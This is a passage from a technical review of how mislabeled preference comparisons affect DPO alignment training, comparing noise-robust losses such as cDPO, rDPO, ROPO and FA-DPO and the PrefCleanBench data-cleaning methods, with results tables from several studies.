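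A small β can help with random flips. While h is close to 0, every comparison has a weight of about 0.5, and the flips only reduce the average pull to 1 − 2ε of its original strength. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that DPO's error stays low for a limited period of training if the data are plentiful and well separated. This period is proportional to 1/β², so halving β makes it four times as long. But if the labels are wrong in a consistent way, a small β also lets the model move further in the wrong direction.

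Repeated passes over the data weaken the averaging. The balance between correct and flipped labels depends on similar comparisons sharing one margin, but a large model can memorize individual comparisons and so fit a flipped label while still fitting similar, correctly labeled ones. Song and colleagues found that the loss on confirmed errors in HH-RLHF rose well above the loss on clean comparisons during a single pass. Liang and colleagues found that the losses on flipped and unflipped comparisons became more alike between the first pass and the second, which suggests memorization.

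With 20% of the labels flipped, extra passes over the data also made the models worse. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, Llama-2-7B's win rate fell from 42.4% after the first pass to 39.2% after the third, and Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two.

### How much win rate random errors cost

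Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the cost on TL;DR and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters write eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the truth, so the researchers knew which labels were wrong. They introduced errors in three ways:

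- Random noise consists of random flips.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is its lead in score and γ controls the amount of noise. Most errors therefore fall on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before comparing them, like an inaccurate reward model.

They then trained the model with DPO and counted how often its responses beat those of the original SFT model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers, including *ROPO*, cite the 30-point drop without mentioning that it occurs only at very high noise rates. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but less than half the time with 50% wrong.

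Averaging predicts roughly this shape. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped keeps 64% of its original value. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% reduces the value from 4% to 1%, a loss of three quarters of what was left.

The three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But with all three, the better response is more likely to win any given comparison as long as the overall error rate is below 50%. The experiment did not include a bias that many annotators share.

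The researchers also tried training only on comparisons with a large gap between the two scores. They converted each gap into a confidence, σ(|Δ|), and removed pairs below a threshold. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate at every noise level on both tasks, although it removed more than half the data. Both kinds of noise flip labels more often when the gap is small. For example, when stochastic noise had flipped 20% of the TL;DR labels, a pair exactly at the threshold had an 18% chance of a wrong label, while a near-tie had almost 50%. Filtering did not help with random noise, because it removed the same proportion of correct and flipped labels. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data to train on.

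These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect, because the filter used the same reward model that had defined the correct labels. Stronger regularization did not help. Raising β above 0.5 sometimes lowered the win rate, and so did raising the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training).

Liang and colleagues tested random flips on larger models. The table shows DPO's win rates according to GPT-4, against text-davinci-003 for the first two datasets and against the dataset's own chosen summaries for TL;DR:

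| Model and training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca comparisons | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca comparisons | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

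The loss at 40% flips ranges from 4 to 22 points. TL;DR suffered most with both models, perhaps because its opponents were harder to beat than text-davinci-003. (The 90.6% is Zephyr's published score, not a new run, so the first row is a slightly uneven comparison.)

Another reason for such differences, according to Im and Li, is how far apart the two kinds of example lie in the model's internal representations. They trained Llama models on statements about particular attitudes and flipped up to half the labels. Llama-3.1-8B separated examples about willingness to make acausal trades much more clearly than examples about the desire to remove safety precautions (18.3 against 5.1 on their measure). Its accuracy on the first set held up to a higher flip rate, while its accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly. The instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and was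 more robust, and a smaller model was worse in both respects.

Im and Li expect their guarantee to extend to cases where the flip probability varies between comparisons, with the average rate in place of ε. This seems safe only if the probability doesn't depend on the content of the comparison.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested flips that depend on content. They built a model that gave each comparison a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of the responses, then reversed the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8. This concentrated the wrong labels in certain kinds of comparison, where they could not average out.

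The researchers trained Pythia-1B for one pass on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset with a much clearer difference between chosen and rejected responses. They used both DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy on test comparisons without added flips:

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, SimPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, SimPO |
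|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 63.6% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 58.6% | 60.9% |

On HH_Golden, the DPO model seems to have learned most of the flips along with the correct labels. A model that learned the flips perfectly would reverse its choice on every comparison of the affected kind and score 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% at the four flip rates. The DPO model's scores are at most about 4 points higher. The UltraFeedback scores are harder to interpret because the researchers removed close pairs before adding flips but trained on the full dataset for the 0% row.

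Larger models also lost accuracy when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%. With DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 65.0% and Mistral-7B's fell from 71.4% to 62.1%. With SimPO, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 57.1% and Mistral's fell from 67.0% to 63.8%.

Flipped labels damaged Pythia's writing on HH_Golden much more than its accuracy scores indicate. With 10% of the labels flipped, the DPO model still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, but its win rate against the SFT model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. DPO's gradient weights may explain part of this. If the model has learned a margin of 3 on the easy comparisons, each correct label has a weight of only 0.05, while a flipped label that contradicts the learned margin has a weight of 0.95. The flipped 10% of the data then has more than twice the total weight of the other 90%.

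Pythia's win rate on UltraFeedback did not follow its accuracy. It fell from 67.0% to 56.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, then rose to 64.7% at 30% and stayed there at 40%. The judge's instructions gave harmlessness the highest priority, so the judge is a questionable choice for a dataset about general helpfulness. Xu and colleagues also seem to have trained each model only once.

### When the example answers are wrong too

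Real projects often have errors in both instruction and preference data. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* by using a small model as an unreliable supervisor. It wrote example answers to train a larger model, and a second small model compared the larger model's responses. The tasks were GSM8K, database queries from BIRD, and a mixture of Alpaca instructions and unsafe requests.

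After SFT, the larger model did better than the smaller model whose answers it had learned from, but DPO added little or nothing. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model supervised by a 2-billion-parameter one scored 35.9% after the first round of DPO and 34.1% after the fourth. Both scores came from training on only the 15% of comparisons that the small model was most confident about. Using all of them lowered the first-round score to 32%.

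The unreliable comparisons were the main obstacle, because DPO improved the same SFT model when the researchers supplied correct ones. With correct comparisons, a smaller β gave better results, since the model had to change a lot to unlearn the errors from SFT. With unreliable comparisons, a small β made the model worse as training continued, an example of over-optimization. A large β prevented this but also stopped the model from correcting its earlier errors, so only a narrow range of β values gave any improvement.

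This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found no benefit from a larger β. The results may differ because the kinds of error differ. Random flips mostly shrink the margins, and a larger β shrinks the model's response to them even further. A small model's errors are more systematic, so it helps to limit how far the larger model follows them.

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to improve the example answers instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has four steps:

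1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the instructions in the half it was not trained on, so that it cannot simply repeat the mistakes it learned there.
3. Compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins. At most 15% of the answers change in a round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
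4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the updated set.

The data improve as long as the comparisons choose the better answer more often than the worse one. A wrong choice puts one bad answer into the training set, but the next model starts afresh and doesn't inherit everything the last one learned. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 36.5% after the first round to 38.5% after the third, then fell to 37.9%. The method also beat DPO in the other three settings, two of which used a 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing answers without comparing them made the models worse, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

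The researchers then repeated the experiment with people. Online workers wrote 1,000 answers to Alpaca instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had up to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that nobody has mapped, and another chose a model's correct explanation to replace it. Over two rounds, label refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. With a small β, DPO improved the model quickly and then levelled off, while with a large β it improved the model slowly. However, the workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly accurate, so this experiment tests the effect of bad comparisons less well than the one with small models. None of the experiments tested reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might respond differently.

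### A study that found no effect

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, report no correlation between the quality of preference data and DPO's performance. They trained Zephyr-7B on 5,240 comparisons from the GAIR dataset, which has labels from both people and GPT-4-Turbo, and flipped up to 75% of them. They also ran the experiment on UltraFeedback and put the results in an appendix. The model's MT-Bench score before this training was 6.75, and the scores afterwards were:

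| Labels flipped | GAIR, GPT-4-Turbo labels | GAIR, human labels | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 | 7.23 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.76 | 6.87 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 | 6.69 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 | 6.40 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 | 5.93 |

The GAIR scores hardly change even when most of the labels are wrong, probably because the model learned very little from this dataset even without flips. Training on the unflipped human labels left its score slightly below the starting point, and training on GPT-4-Turbo's labels raised it by only 0.24, so there was almost no improvement for flips to undo.

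Memorization may be why the model learned so little. With human labels and β at 0.1, the training loss fell to 0.031 over two to three passes, meaning the model gave the recorded labels a probability of about 97%. People agree with one another far less often than that. A model can memorize thousands of individual labels without learning any general preference from them, right or wrong. When the researchers lowered β to 0.00625, the score with unflipped human labels rose to 7.18, and flipping 5% of the labels reduced it to 7.08. They did not test higher flip rates with this setting.

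The test could also have missed changes in ability. MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight subjects, and GAIR covers these subjects very unevenly. Devanathan and colleagues counted 1,336 GAIR comparisons involving writing and only 39 involving science and engineering.

The researchers' own results on UltraFeedback, a dataset more than ten times as large, contradict their main finding. Training on unflipped labels improved the model, and its score fell with each increase in the flip rate. Small differences mean little here, since the score rose from 7.23 to 7.42 when the researchers removed a quarter of the data. But the fall to 5.93 is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

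The study's other negative result is more convincing. Label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong, scored lower than plain DPO at every flip rate on both GAIR and UltraFeedback. After the researchers tuned β for both methods with 5% of the human labels flipped, the scores were almost identical (7.06 and 7.08).

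## The case for changing the training loss to allow for wrong labels

Noise-robust losses keep every comparison in the dataset but change how strongly each label can affect the model, so a developer does not need to find the wrong labels first. The simplest is label smoothing, which did not help in Devanathan and colleagues' experiments. Some of these losses require an estimate of the flip rate ε. Others weight each label using the model's margins during training.

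### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Let L(+) be the DPO loss on a comparison with the label as given, and L(−) the loss with the label reversed:

L(+) = −log σ(h) and L(−) = −log σ(−h)

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing applied to DPO. It treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)L(+) + εL(−)

The slope of the cDPO loss with respect to the margin h is σ(h) − (1 − ε), which is zero at h = log((1 − ε)/ε). When ε is 0.2, training stops widening the margin at 1.39 and narrows it if it goes higher. This limits how far a model can go in memorizing one label, whereas plain DPO has no stopping point on a single comparison.

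Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their loss, robust DPO (rDPO), is

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)L(+) − εL(−)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. To see why, let A be the DPO loss with the true label and B the loss with the opposite one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is true, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, and A and B change places. The average is

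[(1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε)

The terms in B cancel. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is A.

For example, suppose that ε is 0.2 and the model favours the better response by a margin of 2. With a correct label, L(+) is 0.127 and L(−) is 2.127. The three losses are then:

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average (80% correct, 20% flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|
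| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| cDPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| rDPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

The average rDPO loss matches the clean loss of 0.127. The average cDPO loss is further from it than the average DPO loss, because cDPO adds to the effect of flips instead of undoing it. Random flips multiply the gap between two responses' win rates by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − 2ε again. If the true margin is 2 and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO learns a margin of 0.99, cDPO learns 0.56 and rDPO learns 2.

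### What rDPO guarantees and what it costs

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward of a model trained with rDPO falls short of the best possible reward by at most an amount of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that flips are random with a known rate below one half. It also assumes a simplified language model, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and an SFT model whose responses cover those features well.

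rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to match DPO trained on clean labels, the same factor as for an ordinary reward model. It corrects the margins, but it cannot restore the information lost when labels were flipped.

rDPO's correction also increases the weight of each flipped label. DPO weights a comparison's gradient by σ(−h). cDPO subtracts ε from this weight, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 when ε is 0.2. When the model favors the better response by a margin of 2, rDPO raises the weight of a correct label from 0.12 to 0.45 and that of a flipped label from 0.88 to 1.21. The flipped labels do less harm overall only because there are four times as many correct ones.

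This depends on similar comparisons sharing a margin. If a model can memorize comparisons one at a time, rDPO keeps increasing their margins, because its weight cannot fall below ε/(1 − 2ε). Repeated passes over a small dataset should therefore be riskier with rDPO than with cDPO.

A wrong guess for ε causes a different problem. If a share q of labels favours one response and the developer assumes a flip rate of e, rDPO fits the margin for which

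σ(h) = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

When the true margin is 2 and the true flip rate is 0.2, q is 0.73, and the learned margin depends on the guess as follows:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | Grows without limit |

Assuming too low a noise rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which does no more harm than plain DPO. It is worse to assume too high a rate, because the loss has no minimum when the assumed rate is above 0.27. Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates noise only when the assumed rate is exactly right, and that developers do not know the true rate. Estimates of the rate for HH-RLHF alone range from 15% to 39%.

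### Losses that need no flip rate

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = (h − ½)²

IPO was designed to address overfitting. Most comparisons have only one label, so every preference looks certain, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin indefinitely. IPO instead aims for a fixed margin of ½, without estimating anything about the labels. If a share q of labels favours a response, the best margin is q − ½, so flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies every margin by 1 − 2ε. A developer can compensate for this uniform change by adjusting β.

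ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, adds a bounded term to the DPO loss:

L_ROPO = [4α/(1 + α)²] · [L(+) + α σ(−h)]

The constant α is 14 in their main experiments, so the new term dominates. For a given label it equals s = σ(−h), and for the reversed label it equals 1 − s. Averaged over random flips, it becomes

(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) = ε + (1 − 2ε)s

Label flips at any rate below one half rescale this term of ROPO's loss and add a constant, but they do not move its minimum. ROPO also gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. At a margin of 2, a flipped label has about 1.5 times the weight of a correct one, compared with more than seven times in DPO.

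However, the bounded term is smallest when the model is certain, so using it alone would train the model to be certain of the majority's preference even when opinion is split 60/40. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for this reason.

Partway through training, ROPO ranks comparisons by their loss and drops the 20% with the highest loss, without estimating the flip rate. When Liang and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, 60% of the dropped comparisons had flipped labels, compared with 34% when they ranked by the DPO loss. The model then writes new responses for the prompt in each dropped comparison, and ROPO adds a comparison in which one of the original responses is preferred to a new one.

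Another option is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the least favourable of a range of datasets close to the real one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to DPO.

### Estimating how far to trust each label

All of these losses apply the same formula to every comparison. Soft labels instead give each comparison its own probability s that the chosen response is better. The loss has the same form as cDPO's, with 1 − s in place of ε, so its target margin is log(s/(1 − s)). It works for reward models as well as DPO, and Wang and colleagues used it to soften suspect labels in HH-RLHF.

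The value of s can come from the votes of several annotators, or from how strongly one annotator preferred a response. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests rough values. The repeat rate was 73.9% for "much better" verdicts and 58.6% for "slightly better" ones. If each person's two answers were independent, these rates correspond to s values of about 0.85 and 0.71, and so to margins of 1.7 and 0.9.

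Soft labels preserve any bias in the votes behind them, such as hurried annotators' preference for long answers.

Xu and colleagues estimate a flip probability for each pair in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). They use logistic regression on three kinds of feature: the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities that the model gives them, and their implicit rewards. If ε(x) is the estimate for a comparison and p = σ(h) is the model's probability that the chosen response is really better, the loss is

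L_FA = −log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the regression. When ε(x) is 0, the comparison trains the model as in DPO. At 0.5, the comparison has no effect, and above 0.5 it trains the model towards the opposite preference.

This loss makes better use of a known flip rate than cDPO does. With enough data, the model reproduces the observed win rates when p equals the true preference, so the margins do not shrink. The loss also has an upper limit, unlike rDPO's. When ε(x) is 0.2, the loss on a single label cannot exceed 1.61. With the same ε(x) and a margin of 2, a flipped label has a weight of 0.23, about a quarter of its weight in DPO.

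*RE-PO* criticizes standard methods for treating all labels as equally reliable, although annotators differ in expertise and some put in little effort. Its remedy is to estimate the reliability of the labels. In general, Bayes' rule can combine an assumed flip rate with the model's current view to give the probability that a label is right:

reliability = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With a flip rate of 0.2, a label has a reliability of 35% if the model's margin is 2 against it and 97% if the margin is 2 in its favor. Using this reliability as a soft label gives exactly the same update as the FA-DPO loss.

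Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do without both the flip rate and the features. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability of its label becomes

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A weight w of 1 means that the label is fully trusted, ½ means that it carries no information, and 0 reverses it. If each weight could take any value, training would set it to 0 whenever the model's preference differed from the label, and no label could correct the model. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for lowering w. A weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model favors the other response by more than a set cut-off, measured against the typical spread of margins. For a language model, they use plain DPO for the first 7% of training so that there are margins to use in this comparison.

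There is a limit to what such methods can detect. Luo and colleagues show that even a test that knew the true margin d would misjudge whether a single label had been flipped with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

if a flip and a correct label were equally likely beforehand. This comes to 12% for a margin of 2 and 38% for a margin of 0.5. Flips between close responses are largely undetectable from one label, however clever the loss.

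### Simulations with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO. With rDPO it was 0.99, the same as with DPO on clean labels. In a second test, they trained separate reward models and then used reinforcement learning. Smoothing helped in this test, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

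Luo and colleagues compared the losses more systematically with a linear model in which they knew the true preferences. They ran 12 settings, with 100 repetitions of each. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true parameters as a fraction of the true size, so lower is better. The "exact likelihood" row uses the FA-DPO formula with one flip rate for all comparisons:

| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
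|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

cDPO was worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as its double shrinkage would suggest, and rDPO was far better whenever there were flips. With clean labels, rDPO had by far the largest error of the five. The likely cause is that it had to choose its flip rate from a short list of values, which apparently did not include zero.

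However, almost all of the improvement was in the size of the margins. Luo and colleagues also measured the angle between the estimated and true parameters, whose direction determines how a model ranks responses. Averaged over the four flip rates, the angle was about 21 to 22 degrees for every method, including DPO, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the true labels. The flips added random error to the direction but did not bias it, and none of the losses removed much of that error. A developer can already offset some of the shrinkage in DPO's margins by tuning β, which may be why rDPO gains less on language models than in this simulation.

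### Language models with random flips

Liang and colleagues compared five losses on two 7-billion-parameter models. These are the win rates after they flipped 40% of the labels, according to GPT-4:

| Loss | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, TL;DR | Llama-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.7% | 49.6% | 35.2% |
| cDPO | 58.9% | 49.4% | 43.0% |
| IPO | 82.9% | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| rDPO | 83.2% | 52.6% | 46.0% |
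| ROPO | 87.7% | 75.8% | 79.2% |

rDPO beat DPO at this flip rate on both models and all three datasets (the third was the Alpaca comparisons), by between 0.5 and 11 points. IPO's results varied too much between models to support a general claim.

ROPO's lead is large, but it may not come mainly from handling errors. On TL;DR, it also beat DPO by 16 and 22 points with no added label flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset contains many natural errors. But ROPO also trains on extra comparisons in which an original response is preferred to one of the model's own, and the TL;DR test measures whether the model's summaries are as good as the originals.

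Liang and colleagues tested ROPO's parts separately with Mistral on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and also filtering out high-loss comparisons raised it to 88.1%. Adding the extra comparisons then lowered it slightly. By these figures, the loss contributed about twice as much as the filtering, although Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part.

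Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, an advantage no developer would have. They also included PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, which uses a fixed formula to judge from each margin whether a label is clean, flipped or a tie. A reward model compared the responses with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good:

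| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO, DPO and rDPO rank in the same order as in the simulation. Even with the correct flip rate, rDPO recovered only about a third of what DPO lost when 30% of labels were flipped.

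Finding flipped labels may not be what produced the apparent complete immunity to flips in the last two rows. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, but Luo and colleagues calculated from the final model that it corrected flipped comparisons no more than correct ones. RW-DPO was better at finding flips, but it lowered the weight of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. Both methods also ranked clean test pairs less accurately than DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's accuracy was 61.2% and DPO's was 65.3%, while cDPO had the highest accuracy (66.9%) and the lowest win rate. The losses may differ mostly in how far they let the model move from its starting point, which matters with or without flips. The immunity also appeared only after a second pass over the data. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30%.

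### Flips that follow a pattern

A single flip rate is the wrong model when errors concentrate in certain kinds of comparison. Xu and colleagues tested this with their simulated flips, which depended on features such as length. The table shows results for Pythia-1B:

| Loss | UltraFeedback accuracy, 20% flipped | 40% flipped | HH_Golden accuracy, 20% flipped | 40% flipped | HH_Golden win rate, 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
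|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 59.0% | 53.9% | 82.5% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 61.7% | 47.7% | 87.8% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 58.9% | 54.1% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 69.8% | 70.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 82.9% | 78.6% |

The losses that treat all comparisons alike did little for accuracy, and with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO did worse than DPO. They did protect the quality of the model's writing on HH_Golden, where cDPO more than doubled DPO's win rate with 20% of labels flipped, although its accuracy was slightly lower. This is some evidence that smoothing limits the damage from wrong labels, even though it does not correct the preferences.

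FA-DPO almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on HH_Golden and had the highest accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But the test suited FA-DPO unusually well, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model, the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but these were still among the features that determined the flips. Real annotators may make mistakes for reasons that none of the features capture.

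The method also needs a warm-up period to train the regression before the alternating updates. In one configuration, omitting the warm-up reduced accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of the labels flipped from 98.6% to 85.0%.

FA-DPO's features would also miss part of the bias towards long answers described earlier. They include the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, but not which response is longer. The regression could learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that the errors favour the longer response, so it would also treat correct labels on long, good answers as unreliable.

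Luo and colleagues' simulation points to a more general limit on what changing the loss can correct. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had a skewed distribution, DPO learned the wrong direction as well as the wrong margins. With 20% of labels flipped, the direction it learned was off by 24 degrees. rDPO did not improve on this, and RW-DPO reduced the error only to about 22 degrees. With 40% flipped, every method was off by at least 58 degrees. RW-DPO uses the model's current predictions to assess each label, so if the bias has already affected those predictions, the method may treat correct labels as suspect instead.

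### Natural errors and the choice of flip rate

There is much less evidence on errors that were already in the data than on errors added for an experiment. Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the unmodified HH-RLHF dataset. The improvement in win rate over the SFT model was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, however, rDPO scored below DPO in all six comparisons without added label flips. FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on the original UltraFeedback labels from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was no better than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

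For HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. This is a weak way to find the true rate. Random flips shrink the margins between responses but mostly leave their order unchanged, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the margins are the right size. Choosing the rate by the ordinary DPO loss on held-out labels would be worse. If those labels contain the same flips, a model that has learned the shrunken margins will have the lowest loss, which favours an assumed rate of zero. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by tuning every method on labels they knew to be correct. To do the same with real data, a developer would have to pay people to check a sample of comparisons carefully.

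## The case for cleaning preference data before training

Changing the loss leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. A developer can instead look for suspect comparisons before training and either remove them or flip their labels. Any such method will also flag some good comparisons, and researchers have mostly tested these methods on different data and models. Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench (2025) to compare 13 methods under the same conditions. The best one removed every comparison in which a majority of six reward models scored the rejected response above the preferred one.

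### How PrefCleanBench works

The 13 methods belong to three families:

- Judge model: GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a label is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
- Reward models: One approach trains eight models on the dataset itself and flags the comparisons with the lowest average margins, much as Wang and colleagues did with HH-RLHF. The other uses a committee of six public reward models, each of which votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. A label is suspect if all six vote against it or, in a looser version, if at least four do.
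- Rules of thumb: Some keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety. Others use IFD, the measure of how much an instruction helps a model predict the response.

Most of these methods have one version that removes suspect comparisons and another that flips their labels.

Yeh and Li cleaned HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF (81,105 comparisons between responses to harmful prompts). For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They scored the trained model's responses with a seventh reward model and averaged the scores. They also measured the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the response at least as highly as one from a model trained on the original data.

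The table shows the average reward for some of the methods:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
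| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removal by majority vote scored highest on all four datasets and was the only method to beat the original data on all of them. On UltraFeedback, 10 of the 13 methods lowered the average reward.

The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are convincing. When Yeh and Li repeated the test with four other base models, removal by majority vote raised the score by 0.7 to 1.4 on HH-RLHF and by 1.4 to 2.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the changes ranged from −0.31 to +0.11, so cleaning probably does little for those datasets.

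### How far to trust the scores

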